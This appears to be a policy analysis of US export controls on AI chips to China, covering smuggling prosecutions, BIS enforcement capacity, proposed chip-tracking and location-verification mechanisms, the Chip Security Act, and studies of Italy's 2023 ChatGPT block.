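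China also supported its chip industry before the controls, launching national chip funds in 2014 and 2019. AI Central, a newsletter, notes that the government launched a third fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024, well before the United States eased H200 sales. The controls may have increased the spending and made customers more willing to buy Chinese chips, but China would have sought self-reliance without them.

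Money is another reason for the gap in computing power. Chan attributes the shortage at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as to the controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025 and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably own far less computing power than their American competitors. The two causes are hard to separate because the controls also affect revenue, since a company short of chips can serve fewer paying customers.

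### Effects in 2027 and 2030

Both readings can be right if they apply to different periods. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, allows a rough test. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including rented chips, under two scenarios. In one, the US government bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and stops H200 sales.

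Strict enforcement would have a large effect at first, raising the American lead in computing power from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. If the American total is the same with or without it, smuggling, renting and H200 imports would supply about half of China's computing power that year without strict enforcement.

By 2030 the result depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

| American lead in computing power in 2030 | Slow growth in Chinese chip production | Fast growth in Chinese chip production |
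|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger lead whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly. But the scenarios treat American policy and Chinese production as independent, while critics of the controls argue that the controls speed up Chinese production. If strict enforcement turned slow growth into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and enforcement would have provided an advantage only for the several years before then.

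How likely this is depends mainly on memory and chipmaking equipment, both of which are also under US export controls. More orders do not help Huawei much while it lacks the memory to fill them. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 is closer to Rhodium's slow-growth case. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would strengthen the critics' argument considerably. Estimates of Huawei's output up to 2028 support the view that the controls keep China short of compute, but the forecasts for 2030 are too uncertain to favour either side.

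### American limits and Chinese restrictions

China's own restrictions on foreign chips account for part of the shortage, and their share has changed over time. In April 2025, a US ban stopped sales of the H20 to China. Buyers turned to smugglers, who brought in over $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI. The United States lifted the ban in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself, so the lack of H20s from that point was largely its own choice.

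In 2026 American rules required Chinese customers to use Nvidia's H200 chips only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, as Tom's Hardware reports. A company that followed both instructions could hardly buy any H200s. Nobody can neatly divide the shortfall in sales between the two governments, because removing either restriction alone might not have produced many sales.

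Beijing's restrictions help Huawei by reserving customers for it. But Huawei already could not meet demand in 2026, so turning away H200s did not lead it to make more chips. In the short run, the policy reduced the total computing power in China. The government may accept that loss to guarantee its chip industry a market later. Attributing the whole shortage to export controls would overstate their effect.

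Renting chips abroad is a cleaner test of American policy, because Beijing allowed companies to use Nvidia chips there. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business tracked by SemiAnalysis since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues write that some data-centre operators that had signed up Chinese customers are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and that lenders have paused financing for such projects. Some of this may be temporary, since existing data centres have until February 2027 to obtain licences. Nvidia has also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, which goes further than the rule requires.

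## Prosecutions, inspections and investigations of chip diversion

Epoch AI based its estimate of smuggled chips partly on public allegations, and courts have not yet ruled on most of them. Criminal cases are better evidence than market estimates because prosecutors must name particular people and shipments, and the defence can challenge their claims. But these cases cover only diversion that somebody noticed.

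### The enforcement chain

Enforcement begins with the seller, which must identify its customer and may not ignore signs that the goods are going elsewhere. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the Nvidia chief executive's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, describes a global team that evaluates sales and looks for such signs. Nvidia sells many of its chips through companies that build them into servers, so another company often deals with the final buyer.

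If a sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the buyer and the intended use. Until November 2026, a front company in Malaysia or Singapore that hid its Chinese owners could avoid this review, because exporters needed no licence to sell to local companies there.

BIS officers can also inspect the destination, through pre-licence checks to find out whether a buyer is reliable and post-shipment verifications to see whether the goods are where they should be. If they suspect a violation, BIS can hold or seize a shipment, send a warning letter or open an investigation. It can fine companies itself, but only the Justice Department can prosecute.

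The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. BIS's head of export enforcement gave Congress these figures and said the fine was too small to deter violators (Peters 2026). A trader who makes a 50 per cent profit on each shipment, and risks only the fine, would still make money overall if BIS caught fewer than one shipment in four. Prison is the stronger deterrent, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the exporter broke the law wilfully, whereas BIS can fine a company that broke it unknowingly. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and exporters then need a licence to send it American goods.

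### BIS's money, officers and inspections

BIS had a budget of $235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* reports that BIS asked Congress for $450 million for the following year, including money for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad. Enforcement received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year. According to the law firm Torres Trade Law, it received $122 million in 2026 and would get $301 million under the request.

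The agency has few officers abroad. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that it had 12 and that he wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 11. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* notes that a single officer covers all of South-East Asia and Australia. Most of the smuggling routes prosecutors have described run through that region.

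The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 inspections in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 per cent of them, an average of roughly 140 each. The total covers all products that BIS controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and the report does not give a separate figure for AI chips.

Only 54 of the 1,840 checks were pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it inspected the buyer beforehand for about one application in 560. For nearly all the others, it relied on documents, databases and the applicant's statements. More money would not immediately solve this. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, recommended that the Commerce Department also improve its workforce planning and how it shares information.

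### Smuggling prosecutions since 2025

The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, summarises four of the cases from Justice Department documents:

| Case | Goods | Value | Route to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported; agents stopped another 50 H200s | $3.89 million in payments from China | Through Malaysia and Thailand |
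| Hao Global, Texas | H100 and H200 chips | $160 million, including attempted exports | From Texas by way of overseas shippers |
| Super Micro servers | Servers with B200 and H200 chips | $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary, of which $510 million went on to China | Through South-East Asia |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers | $300 million | From Los Angeles through Kuala Lumpur |

In a typical case, a company buys chips it has no use for, the paperwork hides the real customer, and an intermediary sends the chips on to China. The charges include smuggling, money laundering and violations of the Export Control Reform Act.

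Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025, so their case provides the firmest evidence of the four. The figures for the other three cases come from charging documents and remain allegations unless the defendants admit them or are convicted.

The largest case involves the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, and two other men, one of them a contractor, with conspiring to export servers unlawfully. The indictment does not charge the company.

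Official and press accounts of this case differ about how much reached China. BIS's annual report says the three conspired to export $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Dennis values all the servers sold to the intermediary at $2.5 billion, and the part it forwarded to China at $510 million. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, $510 million would buy about 10,200 chips, equivalent to about 25,000 H100s, while $2.5 billion would buy the equivalent of about 125,000 H100s. The lower figure is the better starting point for estimating the scale of smuggling, because an agreement to export goods does not prove that all of them arrived.

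### Megaspeed

The Singaporean company Megaspeed could matter more than all these prosecutions. Johnson cites reports that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips. That is about 12 times the combined value of the four cases, counting Super Micro's as $510 million. But nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed when the Justice and Commerce departments issued a joint statement on 17 November 2026.

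EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) describes Megaspeed's unusual start. Nvidia certified the company as a cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers abroad. Four days earlier, its ownership had passed from Alice Huang's holding company to a new Singaporean one. At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a data centre. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars, bought chips worth a similar amount and gained Alibaba as a major customer.

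In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed had sent chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that seemed to serve Chinese customers remotely. The reported facts do not prove a crime. Renting out chips in this way was generally lawful until the November 2026 rule. But Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed licences if a Chinese company secretly owned it, and moving the chips on to China would have been illegal. American officials were reportedly looking into possible shipments to China. Nvidia said at the time that there was no evidence of smuggling.

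According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement includes a promise to prosecute any crime that "may have occurred", but no finding of diversion.

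Reports differ on why the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that links the halt to the lawyer's intervention. A few days later, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that prosecutors had asked for the pause. Both explanations could be true, since investigators often stop a civil inquiry when a criminal one begins, and the company could also have applied pressure. House Democrats have demanded the department's records (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Their joint statement does not accuse Nvidia or any official of wrongdoing.

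Jensen Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators asked about his relationship with Alice Huang, which he had not disclosed. The relationship raises the question of how independently Nvidia vetted this customer.

Jensen Huang told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and said that no company could stop smuggling alone. In his written statement, he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He thus denied knowledge of diversion but did not deny that it took place. By the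 time of the hearing, Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer, and its board had set up a committee on export controls.

What a company knew matters in criminal cases because prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed. If officials warned Nvidia early and it kept selling to Megaspeed, its defence would be much weaker. Sales by other companies are a separate problem, since Megaspeed reportedly continued to receive chips from Nvidia's customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

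### The approval of New Matrix

Smuggling bypasses licence review, but the review can also fail. In early 2026 the Commerce Department approved a Chinese company called New Matrix to build H200 chips into servers. Reporters later visited its registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found a bare building with wires hanging in place of lights. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of a New York Times investigation, found little evidence that the 17-month-old company existed in China.

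The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it. Company registers connected its owner to a Chinese investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies linked to the fund. 彭 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, points out that this is speculation and no government has confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes a second approved company with an empty office. It also quotes Liza Tobin, a former White House official, who doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing the necessary checks.

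An empty registered office is weak evidence by itself, because a new company may work elsewhere. But an exporter applying under the H200 rule must describe the physical security of the site where the chips will go, so BIS should have an address on file where an officer could look for them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that buyers can redirect chips after import and that American officials have little leverage inside China, so inspection may still be difficult.

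The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* also cites three unnamed people who allege that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS, however, says in its annual report that it has ended the "rubber-stamping" of licences and granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025. The previous administration had granted more than 2,100. These claims do not address the complaint about New Matrix, which concerns an owner's connection to a blacklisted fund.

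Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). House records show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). If those records are still accurate, the New Matrix approval exposed a possible weakness in the review but has not yet given China many chips. Nvidia's statement in November that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China makes it more likely that few have arrived.

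### How much diversion the cases establish

The guilty pleas in the Hao Global case establish that people have illegally exported advanced AI chips from the United States. Prosecutors in the other cases describe routes through Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere in South-East Asia. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records also suggests diversion through Malaysia.

The four cases also give a rough minimum for the alleged volume. Dennis puts their total at about $974 million, although this figure mixes server values, attempted exports and payments. Even if the full amount had been spent on B200 servers at $400,000 each, the chips would equal about 49,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

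The 7 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of smuggled chips that investigators catch. Epoch AI reached its smuggling estimate partly by assuming what share of smuggling comes to light, so dividing the court cases by that estimate partly reproduces the assumption. Case files contain no independent count of undetected shipments. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because careless smugglers are easier to catch and investigators find more where they look.

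Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants investigators to find out how many chips Nvidia and its customers supplied to each data centre. Comparing those numbers with the number of chips on site would give a much better estimate of how many are missing.

### Whether more prosecutions mean more smuggling

The number of prosecutions depends on both the amount of smuggling and the share that investigators detect and can prove, so it can rise even as control over the trade weakens. BIS reports 162 indictments for export offences of all kinds in 2025, up 45 per cent from 112 in 2024. If each indictment represents the same amount of smuggling, smuggling could have stayed the same while the share detected and proven rose by 45 per cent, or it could have doubled while that share fell by 28 per cent.

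Officials use both explanations. The joint statement on Megaspeed presents the 17 defendants as proof of an "extremely strong track record". Peters, asking Congress for money and tougher penalties, said that violators were diverting more and that there was more misuse than BIS had the resources to handle. Larger budgets should lead to more cases even if smuggling does not grow. The H20 ban of April 2025 and growing Chinese demand for chips also gave smugglers more reason to trade.

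Penalties are an even poorer measure. BIS collected about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. A settlement with the design-software company Cadence accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties, and that case did not concern AI chips.

Cases also take time, so the charges filed in any one year partly reflect smuggling in earlier years. The Megaspeed investigation, for example, began in 2024 and had produced no announced charges by mid-November 2026. The November 2026 rule also makes some previously lawful sales illegal. Prosecutions could therefore rise in 2027 even if the same number of chips reaches China.

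Inspections could help distinguish between the two explanations if BIS chose sites at random and published how often chips were missing. A rising share of failed inspections would point to more diversion, regardless of the number of prosecutions. BIS's annual report gives the number of inspections but not how many found a problem.

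## Tests of technical ways to enforce a limit

BIS has few officers abroad, so it can inspect only some of the data centres that hold AI chips. Engineers have proposed technical ways to monitor the rest. A registry and location checks would show where a chip is, while cloud companies' records and the behaviour of their machines could show who is using it and for what. Ansari's review of hardware-level methods gives a measured accuracy only for classifying what a machine is doing from its behaviour.

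### Chip registries

Under a chip registry, the manufacturer would give each chip a unique identifier at the factory, and each seller would record the buyer and the delivery address. Owners would report every resale or move until they scrapped the chip. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so few would need to assign identifiers. Ansari cites proposals for such registries but no trial. Tiny irregularities from manufacture could also identify a chip and would be harder to forge than a serial number, but this method needs more research.

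A registry cannot detect an unreported move, but it makes inspections more efficient because an officer can pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. If a tenth of the chips at a large site are missing, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent are missing, the officer needs a sample of about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. Both figures assume that nobody can copy an identifier.

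### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and records the time the exchange took.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

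Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A verified round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that circle includes all of Peninsular Malaysia and reaches Jakarta, but ends well short of China. A 10-millisecond reply would therefore show that the chip was not in China, but not whether it was in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

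The time needed to rule out China depends on the server's distance from the border. The distances below are approximate and leave out disputed islands in the South China Sea:

| Server | Distance to China | Longest round trip that rules out China |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19.5 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 milliseconds |
| Seoul | 350 km | 3.5 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 milliseconds |

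The check works well for Singapore and Malaysia, which matter most because prosecutors have described smuggling routes through the region. It works badly for northern Vietnam, where a data centre that really was there would need a server very close by to pass. The times in the table assume that no link is faster than fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the fastest any signal can travel, a 10-millisecond reply could come from up to 1,500 km away, so a cautious regulator would shorten every time by a third.

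The check can confirm that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A chip 600 km away may take longer than 10 milliseconds to respond, so a regulator would have to treat a late response as a reason to inspect.

The H100 already contains protected hardware that could sign the replies. Ansari cites an analysis by Brass and Aarne, who estimated that several dozen servers would be enough and that setting up and running the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. These figures come from engineering analysis rather than a field trial. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, says that working prototypes exist on H100s. A prototype shows that the method can run, but a regulator would also need to know how often it wrongly flags a lawful chip. More generally, the result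 is only as trustworthy as the chip's secret key and software.

Even a perfect location check would not prevent remote access, because a chip in Malaysia would pass even if its user were in Beijing.

### Cloud companies' records and customer checks

Cloud companies already record the number and type of chips each customer uses, and for how long, to calculate bills. A regulator can use these records to work out the most training compute a customer could have used, by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak speed. An H100 can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour on 16-bit numbers, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours, or 1.4 million with 8-bit numbers. A customer that has rented fewer chip-hours cannot have crossed the threshold on that company's H100s, but one that has rented more may have used them to answer users' requests rather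 than to train a model.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The same records would help a data centre work out whether it supplies Chinese companies with more than the 12 million TPP that the November 2026 rule allows.

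Customer checks link computing use to a named customer. The cloud company verifies who the customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the computing for, much as a bank does before opening an account. The November rule already requires data centres to investigate their customers' owners. But each company sees only its own customers, and the checks don't cover chips that a developer owns. To add up a customer's use across several suppliers, the suppliers would have to share information with each other or with a regulator. Ansari notes that no one has tested how accurate and complete such reports are when customers want to hide something.

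Checks on inference are even harder. *Beyond Training* points out that a training customer is usually a large, identifiable company that commits to a long job, whereas suppliers of inference receive a large number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs.

### Telling training from inference

Training typically keeps many chips busy at a steady, high level, while the load from users' requests rises and falls through the day. To use such differences, engineers measure power, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic in jobs whose purpose is known, then train a classifier on the measurements to label new jobs.

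Ansari reports that classifiers trained on datasets such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a university computing cluster, identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. The result applies to settings where customers cooperate, and nobody has systematically tested a classifier on customers who disguise their work. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads one training run over several cloud companies.

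Even with a 5 per cent error rate, most of a classifier's alarms can be false. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 95 of the training runs but also 495 other jobs, so only 16 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A company could reduce the problem by classifying only the customers that use millions of chip-hours, who are few enough for staff to check each one.

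Power meters alone are much cruder. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Huawei's campus at Horinger has cooling for 286 megawatts, so a run that size would use about 0.05 per cent of its capacity. Larger runs are easier to detect, but their power use alone does not distinguish them from climate simulations or other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would give a false alarm.

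### How the feasibility ratings were made

Ansari collected proposals from the literature of 2022 to 2026, merged those that overlapped and rated the resulting 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a working prototype or commercial system exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and there is no clear way to build "speculative" ones. Each rating reflects the most advanced publicly described version that Ansari found. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

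| Method | Evidence behind it | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Cloud companies already keep them | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification | Tests with 95 per cent accuracy | Currently deployable with cooperative users, otherwise near-term |
| Customer checks | Similar checks in banking | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Engineering analysis | Near-term |
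| Chip registry | Proposals | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Designs on paper | Requires R&D |

The ratings summarise published descriptions and give little information about performance. Power monitoring, for example, is deployable, but its error rate is unknown.

Counting operations inside the chip would be the most direct way to enforce a limit in FLOP. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks would each track a usage allowance and stop part of the chip when it ran out. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up only 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in 2027, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2035. A treaty like MIRI's, which would cap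 training runs worldwide, would benefit most from such counters but could not rely on them for years.

Ansari also wrote *Beyond Training*, which rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference, based on academic papers and the documentation of four AI vendors. A second person independently rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, including monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74. It drops to 0.53 if small and large disagreements count equally. With only seven ratings, neither figure is strong evidence of how well the raters agree.

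*Beyond Training* found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms are "currently deployable", which in this paper means only that a major commercial supplier runs the underlying technology. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that runs the models itself. The paper covers only large commercial suppliers, so it leaves out people who run open models on their own computers.

### Nvidia's tracking software

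Nvidia has had a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, since December 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, customers use the tool to monitor chips across their data centres, and it could also show which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's view that the announcement was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

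The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the time. Even if all were B200s, they would represent only about 1 per cent of the computing power sold worldwide since 2022. The new requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but not to the American front companies in the smuggling prosecutions, such as a Florida business with "Realtor" in its name. A tool that the customer installs works best for honest operators who want to prove they still have their chips. Its value against smuggling depends on what happens when a chip stops reporting.

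### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would legally require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad. On 4 December 2026 it was not yet law, but it was close to becoming law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

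Lawmakers have loosened the act since they introduced it in May 2025. The original text would have required every covered chip to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. According to PolicyRisk, it would also have let the Commerce Department keep what amounted to a registry of each exported chip's location and user. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026. The revision gives the department up to a year and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, company certifications and signal-based location checks.

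The act could therefore take effect without any chip having to report its location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March text for requiring only "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also quotes a clause that limits the department to techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Under that wording, the department could hardly require counters that exist only as designs.

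### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm it.

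Nvidia itself offers software that verifies a chip's location, so the industry now has a stronger case that location checks are untested than that they are infeasible. Trade associations want a technical evaluation before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund replies that they are demanding proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. A trial on a few thousand chips at known sites would settle much of this dispute by measuring how many chips fail the check even though they are where their owners say they are.

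The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that a mandatory mechanism would create new security vulnerabilities. It compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme for encrypted phones that would have given the government a key. The comparison is imperfect because a location check does not need access to the data on a chip. But any added component that answers messages from outside can contain flaws, and a single flaw could affect every chip with that component.

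The privacy objection is strongest against monitoring by cloud companies, whose records can reveal a customer's commercial plans. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual requests to a model intrudes further because it affects users' privacy. By contrast, a reply within 10 milliseconds reveals only that a chip is somewhere in a circle 2,000 km across. Foreign buyers may worry more about control than privacy, especially if the United States could switch off their chips remotely. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the act, says the March text rules out mechanisms that affect how a chip functions.

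That assurance may not protect sales. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would make American technology look government-controlled, even though companies have good commercial reasons to track chips themselves. Neither the industry nor the act's supporters have reliably estimated the sales at risk. Huawei could not meet demand even within China in 2026, so most buyers who dislike tracking have few alternatives for now. They will have more choice if Chinese production grows, and by then American companies may already have a reputation for selling chips that send information to the US government.

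## Before-and-after studies of where restricted activity went

Most technical checks on chips are still proposals, but governments have already blocked AI tools, stopped data-centre construction and banned a particular use of computing. Researchers can compare activity before and after these limits, in some cases using a similar place without a limit to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

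### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy from 31 March to 28 April, the dates given in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). The block was sudden and had nothing to do with programming, so it is a good test of how software developers work without ChatGPT.

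Two research teams used public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Both took the change in output in Italy and subtracted the change in comparison countries, a method called difference-in-differences.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), written while the block was still in force, reported the most dramatic figure, a fall of about 50 per cent in Italian developers' output in the first two working days, followed by a recovery. The figure covers only software releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to install, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The paper found no significant change in their other work, or in anything done by users without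 an affiliation. The fall would also include releases that were only postponed by a few days, such as from Monday to Thursday.

The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It compared four working days before the block with four after it and found no significant effect on overall output. The main measure, whether a user did any productive work on a given day, rose by an estimated 3 per cent or so, with a 95 per cent interval of −4 to +9 per cent.

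*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) counted developers' actions over 16 weeks. Output in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent during the block (interval roughly 2 to 10 per cent) and returned to normal afterwards. The average Italian developer recorded about six actions a week, so the loss was about 0.4 actions a week.

| Study | Users, all countries | Comparison countries | Time after the block began | Effect on output in Italy |
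|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | 2 working days | Releases down about 50%, affiliated users only |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | No significant change |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks | Down 6.4% |

The two later papers contradict each other about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 15.2 per cent among the quarter of users with the newest accounts but did not change significantly among more experienced users. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that users in the newer half became slightly more productive and that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. They suggest that the chatbot's wrong answers had been slowing these users down. The result for accepted changes held after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested,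 but the rise in output became much less certain.

The studies may contradict each other partly because they used different measures. A beginner could work on more days but submit less code in total. The length of the studies explains less, because Bonabi and colleagues also found a fall of 8.7 per cent in the first week alone. Both teams saw only public projects and relied on the locations users gave in their profiles. The safest conclusion is that the block had a small effect on developers' output, and that for most developers the effect lasted no longer than the block.

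None of this shows whether the block succeeded, because the authority wanted to protect personal data, not to reduce AI use. It let ChatGPT return after OpenAI addressed its concerns.

### Ways around the Italian block

Italian users could hide their location, switch to another AI tool or do without. The simplest way to hide a location is a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through another country. On a scale where 100 is the busiest day of the period, Google searches for VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on the first working day of the block and by an average of 21 points over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations. The number of Italians using its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 per cent that week, while use of the ordinary ones barely changed.

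Searches show that people wanted a way around Italy's ChatGPT block, but they don't measure how many people found one. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* cites a 400 per cent rise in VPN traffic from Italy, though that estimate comes from AtlasVPN, which sold VPNs.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs did little to distort their result. They repeated the analysis for the first week only, when they expected few people to have a VPN, and found a similar effect. However, the search and Tor figures show that people began looking for ways around the block on the first working day. If more developers had got around the block each week, the effect should have shrunk steadily. The weekly estimates were falls of 8, 3, 1 and 7 per cent, each with a wide margin of error, so they show no clear trend.

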